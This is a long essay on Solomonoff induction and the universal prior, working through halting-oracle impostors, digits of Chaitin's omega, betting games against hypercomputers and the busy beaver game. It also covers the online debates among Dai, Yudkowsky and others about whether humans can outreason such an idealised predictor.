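That leaves the statement that the box *is* an oracle. A defender of premise 5 could point out that a program can contain a theory of uncomputable physics, written in symbols, and derive forecasts from it. The human predictor presumably contains such a theory, if it works by simulating a woman who holds one. So when this program has nearly all the weight, the agent's forecasts come from reasoning about oracles, and it may seem pedantic to deny that the agent believes in them.

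However, reasoning about something else can produce the same forecasts. Suppose Olga thinks the box is an oracle, while Carla thinks it is a very powerful computer that would go wrong only on questions nobody will ever be able to check. If they give the same probability to every possible observation, no evidence can shift weight between them. If Olga's program is three bits shorter than Carla's, it starts with eight times the weight and keeps that ratio forever.

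If the agent believed whatever its leading predictor believes, it would believe in the oracle because of those three bits, and it would believe in the powerful computer if Carla's program were shorter. It makes more sense to say that the agent's opinion is the forecast both programs give, and that it has no opinion on what the two women disagree about. The possible-worlds reading doesn't help Olga either, because a program can compute the probabilities she would announce, so the world that corresponds to her on the list contains no oracle.

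So premise 5 is true if "the human's conclusion" means her forecasts about the box, but not if it means her view of what the box is. The defender who said in 2010 that the agent "draws the same conclusion the human does" had shown only that it makes the same forecasts.

### An impostor with a limit on its proofs

In the 2010 thread, the participant who raised the possibility of luck also described a precise counterpart to Carla's powerful computer. Given a program, this device answers "stops" if there is a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits that the program stops, and "runs forever" otherwise. The universal prior allows such a device, and no test could distinguish it from a halting oracle, even with all the computing resources in the universe.

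In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high. The search for proofs is finite, so the device is computable. It would take absurdly long on any physical computer, but the universal prior gives less weight to longer programs regardless of their running time, and 3^^^3 takes very few symbols to write.

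A device that searches for proofs up to a certain length is much harder to distinguish from a real solution to the halting problem than a device that runs each program for a limited number of steps. If the second device's limit is 3^^^3 steps, it will wrongly answer "runs forever" for a program that counts to 3^^^3, adds one more step and stops. People can easily see that this program stops. The proof-searching device gets it right because the proof is only a few lines long.

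Another participant proposed a program, P, to catch this impostor as well. The impostor searches for proofs in a formal system S, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. P goes through every proof in S shorter than 3^^^3 bits and lists all the programs that these proofs show will stop. P then loops forever if it is on the list itself, and stops otherwise.

Could P be on the list? Then S would contain a proof that P stops, while P in fact loops forever, so S would have proved something false. If S proves only truths, P is therefore not on the list, and so it stops. But no proof in S shorter than 3^^^3 bits shows this. The impostor searches, finds nothing and answers "runs forever", which is wrong. (This is Turing's trick again, with a size limit added.)

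A third participant objected that nobody could carry out such an analysis within the expected lifespan of the universe. This is true of running P. There are about 2 to the power 3^^^3 candidate proofs, so nobody will ever see P halt and show that the box was wrong. But the scientists don't need to run P. They can ask the box whether P halts, wait an hour, and compare the answer with the short argument in the previous paragraph.

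They do need to know S and trust it. The impostor's defender replied that the trick works only if the tester can guess S, or some more powerful system. Suppose the impostor uses S plus the axiom that S proves only truths. The short argument about P is then a short proof in the impostor's own system, so the impostor answers "stops". The tester can build a new P for the stronger system, but the impostor's designer can then strengthen the system again. The defender also suggested a proof system with an extra rule for detecting trick questions. Every impostor fails on some question, since no program solves the halting problem, but for any finite set of questions there is an impostor that passes them all.

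### Whether anyone could recognise an oracle

The people in Dai's story may therefore have been too quick to believe that the box solves the halting problem. Hal Finney (2005) raised this possibility in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, two days after the story appeared. The impostor he described was far less powerful than one that searches through 3^^^3 bits of proof.

Finney's worry was about P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Nobody knows whether the two are the same. Suppose they are, and the aliens have put a fast method for every NP problem in the box. If the scientists ask the box something they have already solved, a right answer may just mean that it is a better computer than theirs. If they ask something they can't solve but can check, the problem is in NP, so the aliens' method would handle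 it. Finney found it much easier to imagine that P equals NP than that a true oracle exists. He added that a box that could solve everything people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

Dai (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, made two suggestions the following week. The scientists could use the box to look for a proof that settles whether P equals NP. They could ask about a program that searches for such a proof and halts only if the proof's first bit is a 1, then do the same for the second bit, and so on. At one question an hour, a proof of 10,000 bits would take nearly fourteen months to read off, but anyone could then check it without trusting the box. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Finney's explanation that depends on their being equal. However, the impostor with the limit on proofs could produce the same proof.

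Dai's other suggestion was for the case where P does equal NP, which he thought very unlikely. The scientists would make up a random solution and then construct a hard problem around it, such as a map of cities whose shortest round trip they know because they planted it. I doubt that this answers Finney. A fast method for NP problems could also find the shortest trip, by checking whether there is a trip under 1,000 miles, then under 900, and so on to narrow down the length. The planted problems would show that the box is extremely powerful, but not that it does what no program can do.

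No finite exam can show that the box solves the halting problem. Suppose the scientists write an exam with a fixed maximum length. Their questions may depend on the box's earlier answers and on coin flips, and they have a definite rule for deciding whether the box has passed. A program could go through every possible course of the exam and find the answers that give the best chance of passing. It would pass at least as often as a real oracle. The program might need an enormous amount of time, but it is computable, so it has a positive weight in the mixture.

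In the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread, Dai wrote that at least one mathematical logician who had thought deeply about the question believes people can distinguish halting oracles from impostors. This could still be right if recognising an oracle means becoming confident that a box is one, because someone who starts by giving that possibility a small positive probability can become confident by eliminating the alternatives.

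Suppose Olga begins with a probability of 0.001 that the box is a true oracle. She divides the rest among possible impostors, giving half to the weakest, a quarter to the next weakest, and so on. Each time the box gets an answer right that the weakest remaining impostor would get wrong, she eliminates that impostor. After ten eliminations her probability for the oracle is 0.51, and after twenty it is 0.999.

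Olga can only eliminate an impostor, though, if she knows an answer that it gets wrong. Arguments like the one about P let her eliminate many more impostors than her computing power alone would, but still not all of them. If she can only eliminate five, her probability for the oracle stops at 0.03, and further testing won't change it. Her final opinion then depends on how she divided her starting probability between oracles and the impostors she can't eliminate. The agent eliminates the same impostors, but it gave the oracle zero probability at the start, so all its probability goes to the impostors that remain.

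It isn't obvious that Olga has reasoned better than the agent. They have the same evidence and may make the same forecasts. Her extra belief comes entirely from her prior of 0.001, which Dai supports with the intuition that oracles are unlikely but not impossible. Many people will share this intuition, and it is a reason to want a different prior, but the box's record doesn't favor an oracle over the stronger impostors.

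Artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel had gone further in *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), sent within half an hour of Dai's original email. He argued that, for a finite mind, "uncomputable" is effectively a synonym for "uncomputable within my resources", because no evidence the mind can comprehend will distinguish the two. He concluded that both should get the same probability, and that a formal account of induction that gives them different ones is not a correct model of how a finite mind experiences induction.

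The claim about evidence is nearly right, given how much short arguments can establish. The claim about probabilities doesn't follow. Anything uncomputable is also uncomputable within anyone's resources, so the two probabilities can be equal only if the device has zero probability of being computable but beyond the observer. That would rule out the impostors by assumption, just as the universal prior rules out the oracle. Perhaps Goertzel meant that the two phrases have the same *meaning* for a finite mind. If so, Olga is concluding only that the box can do things far beyond her, and the agent can agree.

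### A sheet with a thousand digits of omega

In a later discussion on LessWrong, someone replaced the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens sell humanity a thousand-digit binary number, which they claim is the beginning of Chaitin's omega, computed with a halting oracle. People quickly verify the first few digits, then a few more over the next couple of generations, more and more slowly.

Omega, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. To choose the program, toss a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. Since a particular program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −*L*,

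Ω = Σ 2^(−*L*(*p*)),

where the sum runs over every program *p* that stops, and *L*(*p*) is its length.

Suppose a toy language has just four complete programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. If 10 and 110 stop and the other two run forever, omega is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. Someone who has only these digits can work out which programs stop by running all four and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped so far. When the total reaches 3/8, they know that no other program will stop, because another would push the total above 3/8.

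The same procedure works for a real programming language, where the first *n* digits of omega settle the halting problem for every program up to *n* bits long. These digits contain so much information that no program much shorter than *n* bits can print them. In this sense they are random, and a predictor given them one by one can do better than coin flips by at most a fixed amount.

The sheet's inventor concluded that the agent will give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct no matter how many digits people have verified. Humans will assign a higher probability, because each verified digit is further evidence that the whole sheet is right.

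This would be correct for an agent that never saw the sheet, but a human who never saw it would also be at 50 per cent. If the agent does see the sheet, the thousand digits are among its observations, and a short program can predict that each verified digit will match the one on the sheet. Suppose this program is 30 bits longer than one that treats everything as coin flips. Both programs treat the digits on the sheet as coin flips, so reading the sheet leaves their relative weights unchanged. After that, every match doubles the relative weight of the program that copies the sheet.

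| Digits verified, all matching | Weight of the copying program | Agent's forecast that the next digit will match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.5000 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 25 | 0.030 | 0.5152 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.7500 |
| 35 | 0.970 | 0.9848 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The digits are still random. The agent has learned only that two copies of the same random digits agree, which requires no insight into omega.

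The sheet does cause a problem for the agent, because the evidence comes in slowly. Any given set of axioms settles only finitely many digits of omega, so people can't count on verifying as many as they like. If they get stuck at twenty, the agent in the table is still at 50 per cent, while most humans will have been convinced long before. The figure of 30 bits, however, assumes an agent that has seen nothing but the sheet and the verified digits. An agent with more experience of the world will have seen many printed tables agree with later calculations, and will already give more weight to programs that predict such agreement.

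A careful human would also ask whether the aliens had worked out the first forty digits on an ordinary computer and made up the rest. The agent's list includes this possibility too. A program that copies forty digits and then switches to coin flips has to specify where to switch, so it is longer than one that only copies. If specifying the switch takes ten bits, the switching program has 1/1,024 of the copying program's weight when the forty-first digit comes up.

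One reply to the sheet's inventor was that the agent has beliefs only about future observations, not about the external universe, and that it can outperform humans in some games even if humans have a richer structure of beliefs. Another was that the agent can favour programs that reason with logical theories about abstract things, including halting oracles, and in this sense does have beliefs about the world.

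The inventor had already conceded that computable humans can't consistently beat the agent in the long run, but thought this didn't settle the question. Every digit on the sheet is either correct or incorrect, including those that nobody will ever verify. If they are all correct, humans who believe the sheet have a more accurate belief than the agent does, even if they struggle to turn it into winning bets.

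After forty matches, the agent gives nearly all the weight to the copying program, which predicts that the 900th digit will match if anyone ever verifies it. A human who believes in the sheet expects the same. If nobody ever verifies the digit, the human still has a belief about it, but the agent has made no forecast that could turn out less accurate than the human's. The inventor still thought it most reasonable to say that the agent has beliefs about the external universe, but conceded that the disagreement might be about intuition and semantics, with no practical way to turn it into one about predictions.

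## Two betting games in which a simple strategy beats the agent

The inventor of the sheet could not find a bet in which the humans' extra belief would earn money. The two games Dai had proposed in June 2009 were meant to do something similar, by giving a player who follows a one-line rule an unlimited lead over the agent. Such a lead wouldn't contradict dominance, which limits the agent's log loss but not what it loses by acting on its forecasts. Forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent incur almost the same log loss, yet they can lead to opposite bets.

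### Guessing against a hypercomputer

Dai posted the first game on 10 June. It needs a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can do what no program can, such as computing the agent's forecasts exactly. In each round, the agent guesses whether the next bit is 0 or 1, and the hypercomputer then produces whichever bit the agent thought less likely. The agent plays against a woman who always guesses 0. By Dai's rule, the agent loses if her lead in correct guesses goes to infinity.

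The agent never guesses right, and the woman is right whenever the bit is 0. The bit must be 0 infinitely often, because if every bit from some point on were 1, the agent would eventually expect a 1, and the hypercomputer would then produce a 0.

Suppose the agent uses only Laplace's rule and guesses 0 in a tie. Its first forecast is 0.5, so it guesses 0, and the bit is 1. Its forecast of a 1 rises to 2/3, so it guesses 1, and the bit is 0. The forecast returns to 0.5 and the pattern repeats, with 3/5, 4/7 and so on in place of 2/3. After 1,000 rounds the agent has been wrong every time, while the woman has been right 500 times. But its total log loss is 696.4, only 3.2 more than if it had given every bit a probability of 0.5.

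The real agent would notice that these bits alternate, so the hypercomputer has to produce a less regular sequence against it. The accounts come out much the same. Write the agent's probability for the bit that actually comes in round *t* as 1/2 − δₜ, where δₜ is never negative. Its log loss in that round is at least ln 2 + 2δₜ. The coin-flip predictor loses exactly ln 2 in every round, and the agent can't trail it by more than ln(1/*w*), where *w* is now the coin-flip predictor's starting weight. So

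Σₜ δₜ ≤ ½ ln(1/*w*).

If the coin-flip predictor's program is ten bits long, the right-hand side is 3.47, and the agent's forecast can differ from 50 per cent by more than one percentage point in at most 346 rounds of the infinite game. Its forecasts become nearly even, but it still has to guess, and the hypercomputer exploits whatever small preference remains.

The woman hasn't discovered anything about the bits. The agent never gives the actual next bit a probability above a half, so it gives the first *n* bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. By dominance, every computable predictor then gives them at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ, so none can beat coin flips by more than a fixed amount. In the long run half the bits must be 0s, because otherwise a slightly biased predictor would exceed that limit. After a million rounds the woman has therefore been correct about 500,000 times, as would anyone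 who guessed by tossing a coin.

In his reply to Dai, Yudkowsky agreed that an uncomputable environment could defeat a decision process. He gave the example of repeated choices between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger. If the environment always puts the tiger behind the door that the agent will choose, almost any other policy does better, probably including "always choose the door on the right". But he expected the agent's probabilities to approach 50 per cent so fast that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the doors as a fair coin. The calculation above supports this.

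### What the stakes have to do with it

*Does Solomonoff always win*, a later LessWrong post, compares three ways of scoring such a contest. The first is log loss. In the second, players start with some money and can bet any part of what they have on the next bit at even odds. In the third, players win a dollar for each right guess and lose a dollar for each wrong one, and they can go into debt. A human can beat the agent by more than a constant only in the third.

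The first two games are equivalent. Suppose the agent gives the more likely bit probability *p* and bets a fraction 2*p* − 1 of its money on it. Its money is multiplied by 2*p* if it is right and by 2(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. Either way, the factor is twice the probability it gave the actual bit, so after *n* rounds it has 2ⁿξ(*x*) times its starting money. Against the hypercomputer, it loses every bet but stakes less and less. If its hypotheses include the ten-bit coin-flip predictor, it always keeps at least 1/1,024 of its starting money. The woman who stakes everything on 0 goes bankrupt at the first 1.

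In the dollar game, the agent cannot choose its stake. It risks one dollar on each guess, whether it favors that guess by one part in a billion or is completely certain of it. After a million rounds, the agent owes a million dollars and the woman has roughly broken even.

In the discussion of the post, the commenter paulfchristiano proposed comparing randomised strategies. Suppose the agent guesses 1 with a probability equal to its forecast of a 1, and the hypercomputer can foresee the forecast but not the resulting guess. If each bit is still the one the agent thinks less likely, the agent's expected number of correct guesses is at least half the number of rounds minus 3.47. The woman's number of correct guesses keeps moving above and below half the number of rounds, so her expected lead no longer goes to infinity and the agent survives by Dai's rule.

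This doesn't help the agent in every game. Another comment describes a game in which the player makes a single choice, +1 or −1. The environment then picks +1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two numbers, in dollars, every round forever. Whatever odds the agent uses for its choice, the environment can respond so that the agent expects to gain nothing. One of the two simple strategies, "choose +1" and "choose −1", still earns a dollar a round.

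### Whether an adversary is a fair test

Yudkowsky objected that the environment in the first game is an adversary strictly cleverer than the agent. He argued that in "non-devilish environments", a guarantee about forecasts should generally carry over to decisions. He also thought forecasting is simpler than deciding, so he preferred to start from a proof about forecasting.

A guesser's failure on a sequence built to defeat it is weak evidence against that guesser. A stream of 1s defeats "always guess 0" just as the hypercomputer's sequence defeats the agent. (The hypercomputer applies to the mixture the method Putnam used against computable predictors.) A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* argued that the dollar game also counts against all the agent's competitors, whereas the log-loss game favours the agent alone. The post's reply was that it is easy to invent games that suit a particular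 method, and that nobody had shown the log-loss game to be more typical than the dollar game.

Another question in the post is how Yudkowsky knows that devilish environments are rare. If "rare" means improbable, he needs a probability distribution over environments, including uncomputable ones, and the universal prior can't supply it.

The hypercomputer also isn't essential if the game has a last round. A table can store the first million bits of the hostile sequence. The environment is then computable, but the agent still guesses wrong a million times. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the standard guarantee for a computable sequence with a program of *k* bits: the agent's errors, meaning the probabilities it gives to the wrong bits, add up to at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant. For a table of a million bits, this is about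 693,000. The hostile sequence produces errors of at least one half in each round, or at least 500,000 in all, which the guarantee allows. If the environment had a short program, the guarantee would rule out errors this large over so many rounds.

### The busy beaver game

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, and Dai produced one on 12 June. Nothing in it reacts to the agent.

The game uses busy beaver numbers. In Turing's model of a computer, a machine moves along an endless tape and writes 0s and 1s according to a table of rules. The size of the table depends on the machine's number of internal states. BB(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that a machine with *n* states can leave on an initially blank tape if it eventually stops. BB(1) is 1, BB(2) is 4 and BB(4) is 13, but BB(8) is far too large to write out in digits. No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, or even an upper bound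 on it.

Dai's sequence consists of runs of 1s of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a single 0. It begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, then has thirteen 1s and a 0, then a run of 1s too long for anyone to wait out. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next digit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, whatever the next digit is.

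Suppose a woman knows the rule and has just seen the 0 that ends a run of BB(2ⁿ) 1s. She can't compute the length of the next run or tell in which round the next 0 will come. But she knows that betting on 0 throughout would earn her 1 when the run ends, while betting on 1 would earn her BB(2ⁿ⁺¹)/2¹⁰⁰ over the same rounds, which is vastly more. So she always bets on 1, except perhaps in the first few rounds, where she might know the answer.

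The agent compares expected payoffs, so it bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dai argued that this happens at every run length with a low conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs that number when given the runs so far. "Twice the last run" has a very short program, and so do "twice the last run, plus one" and "three times the square of the last run, plus four".

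Suppose the agent has two hypotheses when a run of 1s begins. On the first, the next 0 will come when this run is twice as long as the last one. On the second, only 1s will follow. The first has 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the second. When the run reaches twice the length of the last one, the agent expects to earn about 2⁻⁴⁰ from a bet on 0, a billion billion times the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it would earn from a bet on 1. It bets on 0, but a 1 comes, so it fails to earn the 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

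These bets would be worth making if one of them sometimes hit a real 0. After the early runs, none does. If a 100-bit program could turn BB(2ⁿ) into BB(2ⁿ⁺¹), one could attach it to the machine that writes BB(2ⁿ) 1s. The combined machine would need 2ⁿ states, about a hundred more to hold the program, and a fixed number to run it. For large *n* that is fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, and with one more state it could write another 1 and beat the record for machines of that size, which is impossible. (A slightly longer argument covers programs that receive all the earlier runs as well.)

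In the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread, a participant asked why the agent would make the bad bets, since the best explanation of the data is surely "all 1s except for the 0s seen so far". Dai replied that the agent uses every explanation consistent with the data, and one with an extra 0 at twice the last run is only slightly less likely. The participant accepted this, then asked whether the agent might break even by guessing the next busy beaver number. Dai replied that this number takes on the order of 2ⁿ more bits to describe.

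### Whether the agent's losses recur

Dai's explanation works for any one run early in the game. But the woman's lead can grow without limit only if the agent repeats its mistake in infinitely many runs, and his examples don't seem to support that.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) prove in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the normalised version of Solomonoff induction, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, can detect any computable regularity in a sequence that otherwise has no structure. In Dai's sequence, when a run reaches twice the length of the one before it, the next bit is always a 1. A program can check when this condition applies, so the agent's probability of a 0 at those positions must go to zero. Once that probability stays below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent stops betting on 0 there.

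Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable patterns, the errors at the positions the pattern fixes have an infinite sum, so the guarantee for computable sequences doesn't carry over. But they also show that the sum of the squared errors is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially in the length of the pattern's program. If the bound is *B*, at most *B* × 2²⁰⁰ errors can exceed 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since a bad bet costs 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total cost for that pattern is at most *B* × 2¹⁰⁰, which is enormous but finite.

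Dai's derivation wrongly treats what the agent has already learned as "sunk". An explanation can put an extra 0 at twice the last run in two ways. It can apply to this run only, but then its program has to specify which run this is. That takes more bits as the runs go by, so the phrase "complexity below 100" leaves out a growing overhead. Or it can give a small probability to a 0 at that point in every run, but then every run counts slightly against it.

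A mixture of two predictors shows how slowly the second kind disappears. The predictors make the same forecasts except when a run reaches twice the previous length, where the first gives 0 a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the second rules it out. They start with equal weights. Each run multiplies the first predictor's relative weight by 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰, and the mixture stops betting on 0 when that weight falls to about 2⁻⁶⁰, which takes about 46 trillion runs. By then the bad bets have lost a total of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, a tiny fraction of the payoff for one correctly predicted 0.

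All of Dai's own examples are quick to compute from the last run, so the same reasoning applies to each of them. Some numbers have short descriptions that take longer to evaluate than any computable limit based on the number's size. The two papers' results may not cover the agent's bets at those positions, and someone could perhaps use them to rebuild his claim. So far, he has shown that the woman does better in particular runs, but not that her lead grows forever.

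The overhead also matters at the start. The table for an eight-state machine takes at most 83 bits, so the length BB(8) may have a complexity not far above 100. If the rest of the program for computing BB(8) took fewer than 17 bits, the agent could bet on 0 in exactly the right round and earn 1, which is more than it would lose in many runs of bad bets.

### Better forecasts and lower earnings

The agent makes bad bets in the busy beaver game but forecasts the real 0s much better than the woman does, and one might use this to try to reconcile the game with dominance. To bet on 1 in every round, the woman has to give 0 a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each time. If she gives it probability zero, her log loss becomes infinite at the first 0. If she gives it a fixed 2⁻²⁰⁰, she loses only 139 at each 0 but also a little on every 1, and over a run of BB(16) rounds these small losses add up to BB(16)/2²⁰⁰.

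She could instead let her probability of a 0 fall with the square of the run's length. Her log loss on the 1s would then be small, but the 0 at the end of the fifth run would add more than twice the logarithm of BB(16), and even that logarithm is too large to write out. The agent does far better because its list includes a program that stores the tables of the five record-holding machines and runs them. The tables take at most 333 bits. If the rest of the program takes 100 bits, dominance limits the agent's total log loss up to and including the fifth 0 to about 300 nats.

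The bound that compares the agent with this woman would therefore allow it to keep making bad bets for a very long time. Each needless forecast of 2⁻⁴⁰ adds only 9 × 10⁻¹³ to its log loss, which is tiny compared with its advantage at the real 0s. The agent stops because it shifts weight to other predictors, which do as well at the real 0s and don't forecast one at twice the last run.

But a good forecast of the 0s earns nothing in this game unless the probability it gives to a 1 rises above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the right round. The woman earns more than the agent in a run, although she forecasts far worse. Premise 4 of the shared-computation argument fails here because updating weights predictors by their forecasts, not their earnings. Her predictor loses weight at each 0, and the agent has no reason to imitate her bets.

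### A sequence with more frequent 0s

Dai foresaw the objection that the agent hardly ever makes its mistake because the runs grow so fast. He suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a sequence *S* that grows much more slowly. Each term of *S* is the smallest integer whose conditional complexity, given the earlier terms, is more than 100.

They are too small for his purpose. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less, so at least one of the first 2¹⁰¹ integers has no such program, and no run can be longer than 2¹⁰¹. Always betting on 1 earns at most about 2 per run, compared with 1 for always betting on 0. If no program may be the beginning of another, as in the universal prior, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Always betting on 1 then earns no more than about 1 per run, so the woman no longer has a reason to bet that way.

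If the complexity limit were raised to 200 bits and the payoffs stayed the same, runs would last far longer than 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, and she could again bet on 1 with confidence. But the agent would then learn that no 0 comes early in a run, because that is another computable regularity.

### Objections in the 2010 thread

Another objection to the busy beaver game in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread was that the human has an unfair advantage, because she starts out knowing that the runs are busy beaver numbers and the agent starts from nothing. Dai admitted that how anyone could come to believe this without inside knowledge is a deep problem, similar to telling a halting oracle from an impostor. But he noted that people usually justify the universal prior by saying that in a computable environment it does as well as any computable agent, even one that starts with an advantage. Yudkowsky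 and others had extended this claim to uncomputable environments, and the game was meant to refute the extension.

Dai is right about what the usual justification covers. The human predictor can include the rule and still be one of the agent's hypotheses. The woman needs the rule only to see why her strategy is good, since someone who always bet on 1 without knowing the rule would earn as much.

Another objection was that the agent would still do better on average over all possible environments, because a rule that helps in one universe does harm in others that look the same so far. For example, a human who sees long runs of 1s with a few 0s near the beginning may conclude that the run lengths are busy beaver numbers, when the next run actually has a length of 3^^^3 minus his telephone number. Dai proposed adding a rule that if the agent has seen a series of ever larger numbers that no short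 program explains, it should give some weight to their being busy beaver numbers. He first wrote that this would surely be an improvement over all possible uncomputable universes, but then withdrew the word "surely".

Settling the matter would require knowing how to average over uncomputable environments. Dai has argued that no probability distribution can be truly universal, so the participants had no agreed average to use. In his later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, he asks a more modest question, whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent people might build, even if it lacked what they would consider correct beliefs.

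A commenter on that list suggested assuming that no relevant physics is uncomputable, in which case uncomputable environments wouldn't matter. This assumption rules out an unlimited lead for the woman over the agent, but not a limited one. The first ten runs of the busy beaver game form a finite string, which a program containing ten machine tables can produce. That environment is computable, and the agent will still make bad bets in it that the woman avoids.

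### Probabilities that nobody can evaluate

Dai drew a more general lesson from the woman's reasoning, which picks the better strategy even though she can't compute how long a run will be. In his message of 11 June, before he had thought of the busy beaver game, he gave a simpler case in which someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101).

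Suppose the alternative is a certain payoff of 1. A machine with one more state can always write at least one more 1, so BB(101) is larger than BB(100). The expected payoff from guessing 0 is therefore more than 1, and she should guess 0. She has proved this without knowing the numerical value of the probability or the payoff.

Demski preferred to describe such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, since logic can prove only some facts about them. He had trouble seeing exactly how they would lead to action when the value of the payoff is unknown. Dai answered that a program can sometimes choose by comparing expected payoffs without knowing their values. It can represent each one with a symbol and look for a proof that one is larger. Reasoning with these symbols seemed to him a way of having the belief. He conceded that many choices would have no such proof. Those required a theory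 of how to act under mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have. He later noticed a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that would also look for changes that were only likely to be improvements.

Such proofs led Yudkowsky to concede in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread that the case for better decisions was "potentially convincing", provided that the agent's goals also refer to its logical models of the world. He did not concede the case for better predictions.

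The concession holds even if the agent eventually stops losing, because the woman can avoid some bets by proving that they are bad, while the agent has to learn this from repeated failures.

Dai thought the woman could also make better predictions if the rules let her write "the probability of a 1 is the *i*th bit of BB(100)" instead of a number. Others replied that BB(100) is a particular integer, so some program prints it. Dai then switched to BB(2¹⁰⁰), which she can still name in a few symbols. The most direct program for it would have to store the table of a machine with 2¹⁰⁰ states, which could take about 2.6 × 10³² bits. The dominance bound still holds for that program, but its constant is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing about the agent's predictions.

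Whether her symbolic forecast is better depends on who evaluates it. If a hypercomputer works out the bit she has named and scores her on the result, she has a perfect record and the agent doesn't. But if someone asks her whether to expect a 0 or a 1, she can answer no better than anybody else unless she can prove something about the bit. In the busy beaver game she could prove enough to choose a strategy, but she probably can't for an arbitrary bit of BB(2¹⁰⁰).

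In the discussion under *Does Solomonoff always win*, Dai asked what would happen if players could write their forecasts as programs that call a halting oracle. The reply was that an agent could take the weighted average of all the consistent predictors expressible in that notation, and the same proof of dominance would still apply. But that average might have no finite expression in the notation, and if the rules require one, it isn't clear what the agent should write down.

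## A human who concludes that the agent's prior is wrong

Someone who has followed these arguments might decide that the universal prior is a mistake. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai counted this conclusion as philosophical progress. In his account, humans began with no concept of probability, worked out expected values, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then came to suspect that both the prior and the updating are wrong or incomplete. He denied that the agent could take this last step.

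If premise 5 holds for every kind of conclusion, the human must be mistaken. The agent would draw his conclusion once a predictor that reasons as he does had nearly all the weight, but "this prior is wrong" is not a forecast.

### What the philosopher's predictor contributes

Suppose a philosopher, Ruth, forecasts using the universal prior, as best she can, until she decides that it gives a certain hypothesis too little weight. The hypothesis takes 60 bits to write down, so its starting weight is 2⁻⁶⁰. Ruth thinks it should have been a half, and then forecasts accordingly. A program can make the same forecasts as Ruth both before and after she changes her mind. If her new forecasts are more accurate than her rivals', this program gains weight and the agent's forecasts move toward hers.

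So the agent can follow Ruth when she changes her mind about priors, but it hardly needs her help. If the hypothesis predicts with certainty what its rivals treat as coin flips, its probability catches up with theirs after about 60 observations. Ruth favors the hypothesis sooner, but this reduces her log loss by only about 41.

The agent's starting weight for the hypothesis remains 2⁻⁶⁰. The agent may predict nearly every word of the paper in which Ruth calls the universal prior a mistake, but it never treats the paper as a reason to calculate differently.

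Dai's other example, the conclusion that Bayesian updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do, shows even more clearly that a human and the agent can make the same forecasts but reach different conclusions. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). The agent has updated on tails, so it sees only a loss of $100 and refuses, but Ruth pays. She and the agent agree about the coin and about what each choice will now cost, so giving more weight to the hypothesis based on her reasoning would not change the agent's choice.

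A participant in the thread suggested a partial exception. A Bayesian that can rewrite its own program might do so if it expects to meet such predictors later and sees that the change will improve its results. It would then have discovered that its old way of deciding gave worse results, but only with predictors that examine it after the change.

### Whether a Bayesian can have a wrong prior

One commenter asked Dai what it could mean for a Bayesian to realise that its prior is wrong, since the prior already fixes how its beliefs will change. Another asked in what sense the prior was wrong, and suggested that if the agent loses money by betting on busy beaver numbers, perhaps making money isn't its goal.

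Human statisticians sometimes look at their data and decide that none of their models is any good. A participant in the thread explained why a Bayesian has no general way to do this. Updating compares hypotheses only with each other, and it can't include "none of the above" because that doesn't assign a probability to anything. A low total probability isn't a warning sign either. If the conjuror's coin alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis assigns that sequence a probability of about one in a million, but it assigns every other sequence of twenty the same probability.

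A human notices the alternation because she thinks of a hypothesis that wasn't on her list. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper about uncertainty over mathematics, describes how evidence she already has can then support the new hypothesis. For example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and this counted strongly in favour of general relativity once Einstein had thought of it. A perfect Bayesian never has this experience, because it has been updating the probability of every hypothesis all along.

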